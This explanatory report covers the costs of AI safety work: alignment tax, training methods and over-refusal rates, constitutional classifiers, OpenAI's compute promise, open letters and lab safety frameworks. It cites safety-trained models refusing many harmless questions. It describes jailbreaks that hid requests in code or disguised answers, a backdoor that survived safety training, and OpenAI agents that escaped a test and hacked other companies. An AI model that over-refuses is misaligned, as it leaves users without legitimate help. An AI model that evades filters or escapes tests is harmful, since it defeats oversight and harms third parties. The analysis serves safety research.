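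Young also distinguishes two reasons for overlap. A small model has to fit many features into limited space, so unrelated ones share directions. This problem shrinks as models get larger, provided the number of capabilities doesn't grow as fast, which would fit Anthropic's finding that small models lost more performance. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves. Persuading people and manipulating them both require understanding what they believe and what will move them, so a larger model may not separate the two skills at all.

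With this theory, researchers could check task by task whether bigger models will be easier to align, which had been a vague argument. Young proposes measuring each task's tax at different model sizes, but he hasn't done so. His calculations cover only average inputs, and he expects a higher tax for the worst-case inputs an attacker would look for. They also take the safety direction as given, so a company could face almost no tax while moving its model towards the wrong goal.

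### From worse reasoning to more refusals

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses much the same geometry during training. At each step, the method calculates which change would make a model safer and which would make it reason better. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. The researchers also trained the models on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time.

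On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. That is far better than any result Huang and colleagues achieved. However, the score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which would matter to a company selling a coding assistant. On a much larger, 671-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues reported a loss of just over one point on a general knowledge test.

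Over-refusal was a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Extra training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate, and lowered the safety score by about three points. Judging by the published safety scores, the good reasoning results seem to come from the version that refused nearly half of these questions.

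In the same comparison, a model using a rival method refused only 2% of the harmless questions, but its safety score was 59, against 96 for the model that refused 22.3%. So making a model safer now weakened its reasoning only slightly, and much of the remaining downside was that it refused innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

Some of these people get less helpful answers even when the model doesn't refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large models with copies from which they had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. They asked both versions harmless but sensitive-looking questions in six languages, and another AI judged which answer was more helpful. On two of the three sets of questions, the safety-trained models refused barely more often than the altered ones, yet the judge often preferred the altered models' answers,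 usually because they were more practical or covered more of the subject.

The loss was generally greater in the other five languages than in English, and in many cases the protection was weaker too. A lab that tests only in English could therefore underestimate the loss from its safety training and overestimate the protection. The method counts the judge's preference the same whether an answer is slightly better or much better, so it shows in which languages answers got worse more often, but not how much worse they got.

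The claim that safe models perform as well as unsafe ones has held up fairly well on standard tests of ability, at least when the developer uses a good method. The claim is much weaker for harmless questions that look dangerous, which those tests rarely include. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness. To find out how much usefulness is lost, a builder needs both measurements for the same version of the same model.

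### What a safeguard costs to run

A builder can sometimes buy back lost performance with more computing, so Leike proposed measuring the tax by how much extra computing it takes for the safer model to catch up. If the model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better result, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one attempt at the rest, the extra cost is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but the model would have needed one attempt at those tasks anyway.)

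Filters add more directly to the cost of running a model, because they need computing every time somebody uses it. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving answers that its training should prevent. In 2025 Anthropic introduced "constitutional classifiers", separate AI systems that check the inputs and outputs of its model Claude and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

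Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But they also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers could still hide a harmful request in pieces across a computer program, or get Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavourings".

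Anthropic's next design dealt with the disguises by having one classifier read both sides of the conversation. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but used 50% more computing, so the company then had to find a way to use the classifier less often.

The solution came from work on probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the numbers Claude is already computing as it runs. In an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe could detect requests about biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, for virtually no extra computing. They hadn't tested the probes against attackers trying to evade detection.

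In the newer system, a probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the computing bill, and the classifier would add 25% if it checked everything. If the probe sends on 3% of conversations, the total increase is 0.1% plus 3% of 25%, or 0.85%. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

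Anthropic puts the actual extra cost at about 1%. The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection. In tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no single attack got it to answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Anthropic counted 198,000 attempts, which uncovered one serious weakness.

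Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on the computing that answers its customers, and charges them $125 million. The first classifiers would add $23.7 million to its costs, leaving $1.3 million of its $25 million margin. The newer ones would add about $1 million, leaving about $24 million. A company might reject the first system even if it cared about safety, while the second is cheap enough that a cautious lawyer could probably get it approved. This example leaves out the cost of the staff who build the filters and the people who attack them, which doesn't rise with every conversation.

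In one month of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original classifiers. But the earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points was an increase over a model without classifiers, whereas 0.05% is the new system's own refusal rate on one model's traffic. The improvement is probably real, but 87% is more precise than the comparison allows.

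Neither number is comparable with the 22.3% that Sun and colleagues found, because they tested questions chosen for looking harmful, and most people using Claude never ask such questions. A low refusal rate on ordinary requests is good for the company, but the system could still be useless to a small group of users, such as nurses who ask about overdoses or novelists researching poisons.

Refusal rates also leave out a gentler safeguard, which is to pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. The user still gets an answer, but it may be worse than the one they paid for. Suppose a company diverts 2% of harmless requests, and for a tenth of these the weaker model fails where the stronger one would have succeeded. The safeguard then spoils 0.2% of harmless requests, four times the refusal rate that Anthropic reported. To show that the safeguard does little harm to the service, a company would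 have to publish how many harmless requests it diverts and how much worse the answers are.

Anthropic's claim about running costs is the best supported of the three, because it is based on numbers from a working product and the company had already admitted that its earlier version was expensive. But Anthropic measured its own system, and the figures apply only to filters for a limited range of dangerous subjects.

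### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Filters cost money, which the leading labs can raise. Research on the hardest alignment problems also needs advanced chips. These are scarce, so using them for safety research leaves fewer for training the next product.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. According to Quartz, OpenAI promised this work 20% of the company's computing power over four years. This estimate of how much computing safety needs was very different from the one in the InstructGPT paper, where RLHF had needed less than 2% as much computing as the original training.

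OpenAI later described the promise as covering at least 20% of the computing it "had secured" by then. That is a much smaller commitment than 20% of everything it might buy afterwards. If a company has 100 units of computing in 2023 and 1,000 in 2027, 20% of the 2023 amount is 2% of the 2027 amount.

The Superalignment team doesn't seem to have received even the smaller amount. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never delivered the computing power. According to Quartz's summary of his report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

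OpenAI said in its defence that the promise covered safety work across the whole company, not one team. Outsiders can't check this without a breakdown of how OpenAI used its chips, and the people who spoke to Kahn were anonymous. But the team was the main reason the company had given for the promise, and the team lasted ten months of the four years. Goldman (2024) reported in May that OpenAI was folding the team into other research after both of its leaders had left. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

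The most likely explanation is that 20% was easy to promise before the chips had other urgent uses. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and OpenAI needed computing power to serve its new customers and train better models. The promise had no yearly schedule and no outside check, so the Superalignment team had little to appeal to when those needs conflicted with its own.

### Delay and lost customers

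Time can be even harder to spare than computing power. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes, much as Leike does, between how well a safe system performs, how much it costs and how soon it is ready. It judges that training AI systems to have human values would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but would probably take longer to get working than other approaches. A system trained this way might therefore lose to a rival released earlier, even if it was excellent and affordable.

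Leike gave some of the few public figures for the length of such delays. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. By late 2022 it could produce a fairly good aligned model in three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code. If a competitor will overtake a new model in twelve months, nine months of alignment work leave only three in which it is the best model on the market. Cutting the work to three months would extend that period to nine.

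But Leike didn't expect the delay to keep shrinking. He thought that existing techniques would stop working once models could do tasks that people struggle to check, and that developing new methods would then cause new delays. The speed of today's alignment training is therefore a poor guide to how long aligning a much more capable model will take.

The evidence is thin, but most of it suggests that caution can reduce a company's market share. Leike pointed out that OpenAI launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney had, and that those two were more widely used, though he acknowledged that the products differed in other ways. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is a clearer case, though the company later became one of the leading labs. A company that paused completely while its rivals carried on would probably lose far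 more market share.

Customers reward some kinds of alignment. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary language models of about the same size, and Leike thought most would still prefer it even if the ordinary models got much more computing power. The alignment tax can therefore be negative when alignment fixes faults that customers notice. But there is almost no evidence that developers can fix hidden faults without losing much time or market share.

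### Do the cheap measures cover the worst risks?

The cheap measures mostly deal with dangers that people have already described. Anthropic's classifiers screen for forbidden subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. They account for 1% of the computing bill, a low price for something that could prevent a terrible crime. But they do nothing to stop a model that pursues a goal of its own while its conversations look innocent.

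An experiment from October 2026 shows why the effort needed to make a model safe depends so much on knowing the danger. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how much training it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same standard of safety. He used one family of models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and published his analysis plan in advance.

The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. For risky statements about what a model would do, a model ten times larger needed about three times the effort, though the growth was steeper among the largest models. For sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, he estimated that a tenfold larger model needed close to eight times the effort, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether effort grows more slowly than model size. If these results held for frontier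 models, correcting at least some visible faults would take up a shrinking share of a lab's budget.

Canale also planted a backdoor in the models, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When the training used the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. The difficulty of removing the backdoor therefore depended mainly on whether the person doing the training knew the trigger.

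The experiment reproduces part of the silent failure that Yudkowsky warned Goertzel about in 2003. General safety training required few resources, but it usually failed to fix a fault that nobody had located. However, a planted backdoor isn't the same as a harmful goal that a model develops by itself, and Canale makes no claim about the most capable models.

Nobody can yet say what reliable protection against such faults would cost, because nobody has a method for providing it. Leike thought the answer might be to have AI systems do much of the research. A safe research assistant wouldn't have to compete for customers, so it could be far less efficient than a commercial model. In his example, the alignment research for a new system would take 1% of the system's development cost if making the assistants safe added no expense. If it added 1,000%, the research would still take only 11%. A frontier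 lab could afford that, but it would have to spend the money on scarce chips, which the Superalignment team reportedly asked for and didn't get.

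## Did open letters change what the labs did?

A lab that devotes months and scarce chips to safety can fall behind a rival that doesn't. One way around this is to publicly ask every lab to slow down at once. The 2015 letter had drawn thousands of signatures by asking only for more research. Between 2023 and 2026, people worried about AI organised four other prominent statements, two of which asked for much more.

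| Statement | Request | Addressed to | Signatories at leading labs | Labs' practice afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI labs, or governments if the labs refused | A few researchers | No lab announced a pause, and investment grew |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Some new safety teams and policies, while development continued |
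| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody named, though only governments could enforce it | Some researchers, but no leaders | Labs came closer to automating AI research |
| July 2026 | Develop the means to slow automated AI development | The US government | More than 1,100 staff, including several chief scientists | Lab leaders endorsed a slower pace, but six months have not yet passed |

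### The six-month pause

The first statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit.

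The signatories also supported their case with OpenAI's own statement that developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast their computing grew. They agreed and said that point had come.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became news, according to Kahn (2023). They included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The Decoder also found three DeepMind researchers on the list. The total later passed 30,000, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed.

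The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. The institute believed that the labs would privately welcome a pause, and that a public promise by all of them would relieve the pressure on each.

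No lab promised the pause that the letter asked for. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wouldn't commit to the idea on a podcast that week (Mollman, 2023). In April, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. For a few months, OpenAI may have been doing part of what the letter asked, but Altman criticised the letter and didn't present this as a response to it, and OpenAI gave outsiders no way to check. Musk had registered an AI company in March, the month he signed the letter, and it released its first chatbot in November. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written on the first anniversary, said that the labs had sped up, if anything. Aguirre runs the institute behind the letter, so he had good reason to report a success if he could find one.

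Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that many people were anxious about AI but feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

Almost none of the signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had signed the open letter with much hope of getting the six-month pause it requested. They said this while the six months were still running, so it wasn't an excuse made after the request had failed. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people. Some didn't think a pause was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed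 with almost every line" but signed anyway. Many wanted to alert regulators and the public.

The sample is small, and people who signed with more conviction may have been too busy to reply. But it supports Tegmark's account and means that the labs were refusing a request that many of its signatories considered unrealistic.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, ten weeks after the date on the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that the heads of all three labs, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, had signed a one-sentence statement that sounded much more alarming than the letter. The sentence said that keeping AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and executives from Microsoft also signed, but no Meta executives did. CIO Dive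 counted more than 300 signatories at the launch and found none from Amazon.

Signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* committed signatories to nothing. Its single sentence contains no action, deadline or budget, and a company could start training a larger model the next day without contradicting it. The statement explains that the organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts took the most severe risks seriously; they had not set out to obtain promises.

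Within months of their leaders signing the statement, OpenAI created its Superalignment team (July) and Anthropic published its safety framework (September). Both companies were already working on safety, though, and nothing connects either decision to the statement. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team within a year of the signing. Signing probably did constrain the lab heads in one lasting way, since they could no longer dismiss the danger as absurd.

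### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement gives no way to measure either condition and names nobody to judge when both are met.

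Published signature counts for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* vary because people counted at different times. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch. The institute claimed over 15,000 by that evening, and almost 65,000 in a newsletter soon afterwards, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. One copy of the statement shows 71,390 signatures, and the institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015.

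Few of the signatories built AI. The institute said that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, but not how many. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, which repeats a newsletter's summary, names only one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, and notes that none of the big labs' leaders signed. The list's strength was its political range. It included Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama.

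In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95% could include people who want regulation but still want to win a race, and people with no opinion.

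The labs didn't change direction. In June 2026, less than eight months later, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Lab employees made the fourth request themselves, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development here means the stage at which AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI systems. The tools might include a neutral way to verify that every company was slowing down.

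The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, but they didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan, "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and almost 1,300 two days later. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, it included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of a newer lab, Thinking Machines. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quoted a count by company:

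- Anthropic: 546 signatories, or 9.8% of staff.
- OpenAI: 350, or 3.3%.
- Google and DeepMind: 199, or 1.9%.

The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Still, Anthropic employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google employees, and Musk's lab was notably absent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the organisers. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. At least one lab therefore helped decide what its employees would ask for, whereas in 2023 the labs received a finished text from their critics.

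The resulting text is carefully drafted and contains neither "pause" nor "extinction". Thezvi thought this was the right compromise, because a stronger text would have lost important signatories. Nate Soares of MIRI was less impressed, and complained that the opening line, about AI's benefits not being guaranteed, was an odd way to describe experts who disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He said that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

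### What followed in 2026

Within two weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders asked for the pause that the employees had avoided requesting. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes his letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He reminded them that each company had talked of stopping if its systems became too risky to control, told them to "stand by your words", and said the Senate would act if they didn't.

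In September the leaders of four big labs endorsed a slower pace. The word "pace" came from the employees' July statement, and Amodei borrowed the statement's title for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This is fairly good evidence that the statement influenced how the leaders talked. By the end of the month, world leaders at the United Nations were using similar language. The Future of Life Institute welcomed this but asked for practical solutions.

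A change in what the labs did is much harder to find. OpenAI paused some training in July, but that was before the statement, and Altman attributed the pause to the hacking incident. Amodei's version of pacing excluded a halt to training. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September wrote that neither his company nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", and that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). In late November, employees of both companies were still telling journalists how much their unreleased models frightened them.

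The statement asked the government for something that would take a long time to build, so four months is too short to judge its effect. The first fair comparison with the earlier letters can be made at the end of January 2027.

### Do builders sign only when it costs them nothing?

Across the four statements, builders signed in large numbers or at high rank only when the text demanded nothing of their own companies. The order of the statements makes this more convincing. If builders had just become more worried over time, some lab leaders should have signed the October 2025 statement, since three of them had warned of extinction more than two years earlier. None did, and that statement again made demands of their companies.

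The best single piece of evidence comes from the spring of 2023. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei declined to support a pause in March, then signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May. They are unlikely to have changed their minds about the danger in ten weeks, but the two documents asked for very different things.

Four statements are a small sample, though, and they differ in other ways. The 2026 organisers collected names only from people at AI companies. Those people had just watched a lab lose control of its own agents, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic soon knew that their companies approved. Some would have signed something stronger. Leo Gao had already supported the ban on superintelligence. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another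 OpenAI employee signed but said he opposed stopping. Because the wording suited all three, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

The 2026 request might also set back the signatories' own companies. If governments did build a working system for pacing AI, those companies would have to obey it, perhaps just as they were about to overtake a rival. So the employees asked for more than the lab heads had in May 2023, but any setback to their companies would come later, if at all.

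### Effects on governments and on staff

The organisers of the 2023 pause letter claimed mainly political successes. Six months on, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to hearings in the US Congress, meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Tegmark thought the letter had started a conversation that politicians then felt free to join. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* likewise credited the letter with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, and linked the debate it started to the upcoming AI safety summit in Britain.

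The British government announced that summit on 7 June 2023, eleven weeks after the pause letter and eight days after the extinction statement. By then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed many people on their own, so the pause letter was probably one of several causes. At the summit in November, 28 countries promised in a declaration to cooperate on AI safety, but none promised to slow AI development.

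The other political results are no stronger as evidence. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, so the letter could at most have made it stricter. President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Six months after the pause letter, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

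Governments can slow the labs when they want to. In the two months before the July 2026 statement, the Trump administration's export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do. None of the letters had achieved such delays.

The letters may have had more effect on what people inside the labs felt able to say than on what the labs did. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who signed the 2023 pause letter, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed a little because of it, but admitted nobody could know. The change in public speech is easier for outsiders to see. A handful of lab researchers signed in March 2023, and more than a thousand employees did so three years later with their employers' approval.

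The extinction statement probably did more than the pause letter to help lab staff speak up, since a company can hardly punish an employee for repeating what its chief executive has signed. But by 2026 the staff also had much more to fear, and some would surely have spoken up without any open letters.

### Objections to the letters

Many researchers in AI ethics, who study harms AI already causes, objected to both of the 2023 statements. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) collects their complaints. One was that talk of extinction "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", leaving less attention for problems such as bias and misinformation. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called the extinction risk a "ghost story".

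The Future of Life Institute replied that people could work on both kinds of harm and that it had supported efforts on both. The pause letter's list of dangers starts with propaganda and lost jobs. Most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed didn't expect an apocalypse, and many shared the critics' worries.

Häggström points out that the complaint assumes a fixed supply of attention. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a month about AI, five on present harms and five on extinction. If a letter leads the paper to switch three of the articles on present harms to extinction, only two on present harms remain. But if frightened readers lead the editor to print thirty articles a month, ten could cover present harms even with twenty on extinction.

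Häggström cites two early studies that fit the second case. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023. In the other, an experiment, people who had first heard about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on ethical problems. Häggström works mostly on the safety side, and he doesn't treat either study as conclusive. ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI in general that year, so the first study can't isolate the effect of the letters.

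Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. That criticism was plausible for GPT-4, but the letter has held up much better as a warning about where the technology was heading. By July 2026, OpenAI's models were finding unknown security flaws and using them to break into other companies.

Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded the lab Inflection AI, had a more practical objection. He told Axios that the people who wrote the pause letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, since many developers signed later statements. But he may be right about the tone, and the organisers in 2026 avoided accusing anyone.

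Their statement drew the opposite suspicion, that it served the companies. A lab that endorses it looks responsible, gives up nothing and can blame Washington if no slowdown happens. OpenAI helped word the statement, which makes this suspicion harder to dismiss.

Geoff Penington of OpenAI made the reasonable point that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, because competing companies generally can't agree among themselves to hold back their products. They may need a government's permission as well as its help. Many of the employees who signed presumably own shares in their companies, and a real slowdown could make those shares less valuable.

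The statement that the labs' employees signed did not call for two useful steps that the labs could have taken without waiting for Washington. Schulman wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Thezvi argued that they were all investing far too little in alignment, and that each would benefit from moving more resources into it even if this slowed its progress slightly.

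## Did one lab's safety framework change its rivals?

The open letters were meant to move every lab at once. In September 2023 Anthropic instead published a safety framework for its own models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) says the policy was meant as an example that other companies could draw on when writing their own. Eleven other companies had published frameworks by the end of February 2025. This makes frameworks the most important test so far of Amodei's theory of a race to the top.

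### How a framework works

A framework usually starts with a short list of dangers. The most common, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. The company then tests its models, usually before release and sometimes during training and after release. Testers have to draw out a model's full abilities, because a weaker test could miss a dangerous one.

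If a model reaches the threshold, the company promises to have stronger safeguards in place. Some make it harder for users to get dangerous help. Others protect the model's weights (its parameters), because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

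Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and the board received their reports. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leaders can also act without the group. Google DeepMind once named three councils to review such matters, but its September 2025 revision replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced this and hundreds of other changes across the companies' frameworks.

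### One threshold, from test to release

A model crossed Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

In one test of Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, though it hadn't concluded that it had. As a precaution, it released the model on 22 May 2025 with those safeguards, which its policy called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

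The threshold doesn't seem to have delayed the release. Anthropic had published its plans for the safeguards the previous October, including vetting users who needed looser rules, filtering conversations as they happened, checking them more thoroughly afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. It also loosened the security requirement on 14 May, eight days before the release, by amending its policy so that the ASL-3 standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Until then, the only insiders the standard didn't have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence.

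Anthropic then tried to find out how dangerous the model's help was. Karnofsky (2026), who had joined the company in January 2025 to work on the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after more than nine months and a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". There may be a long period when a lab can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet show anyone else that it is dangerous.

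### How the idea spread

The idea came from METR, an independent evaluator that began as a project inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a test version of its own |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
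| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul |
| June and July 2024 | Naver and Magic publish |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia publish, xAI only in draft |

Four more companies later joined the Seoul promise, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of February 2025, and the number was still twelve when Zhu compiled his collection in September 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR didn't count as frameworks for severe risks from frontier models.

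The lack of frameworks matters because some of the companies without one build strong models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no full framework at Mistral, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai), Alibaba or DeepSeek. If Anthropic's example had been leading rivals to adopt frameworks, it was no longer persuading new ones.

### Anthropic's example or government pressure?

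Government summits explain the timing of most frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. The deadline for the Seoul promise was the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Seven companies published their frameworks within fifteen days that month. If Anthropic's example alone had persuaded them, they would have had no reason to wait seventeen months and then all act at once. Google DeepMind also published shortly before a summit, four days before the one in Seoul began.

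It is harder to tell whether Anthropic influenced OpenAI. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, OpenAI said it was writing one too. But the British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its November summit, and OpenAI announced its plan the day before the government released the companies' answers. In July, OpenAI and its main rivals had also promised the White House that they would test models for serious dangers before release. OpenAI could have been responding to Anthropic, the British government, the White House or all three.

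Other labs had also helped develop the underlying idea. In May 2023 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organisations jointly proposed testing models for extreme dangers and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. OpenAI had already let Christiano's centre test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in March. DeepMind and OpenAI were therefore moving towards something like a framework before Anthropic published one.

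The wording of government documents is better evidence of Anthropic's and METR's influence. When the British government set out what companies' safety policies should contain, its first item was "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembles the phrase Anthropic and METR had introduced a month earlier. The Seoul promise then committed companies to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. That was the main commitment in Anthropic's policy, written eight months earlier. Governments got most companies to publish a policy, but they borrowed the design from Anthropic and its advisers.

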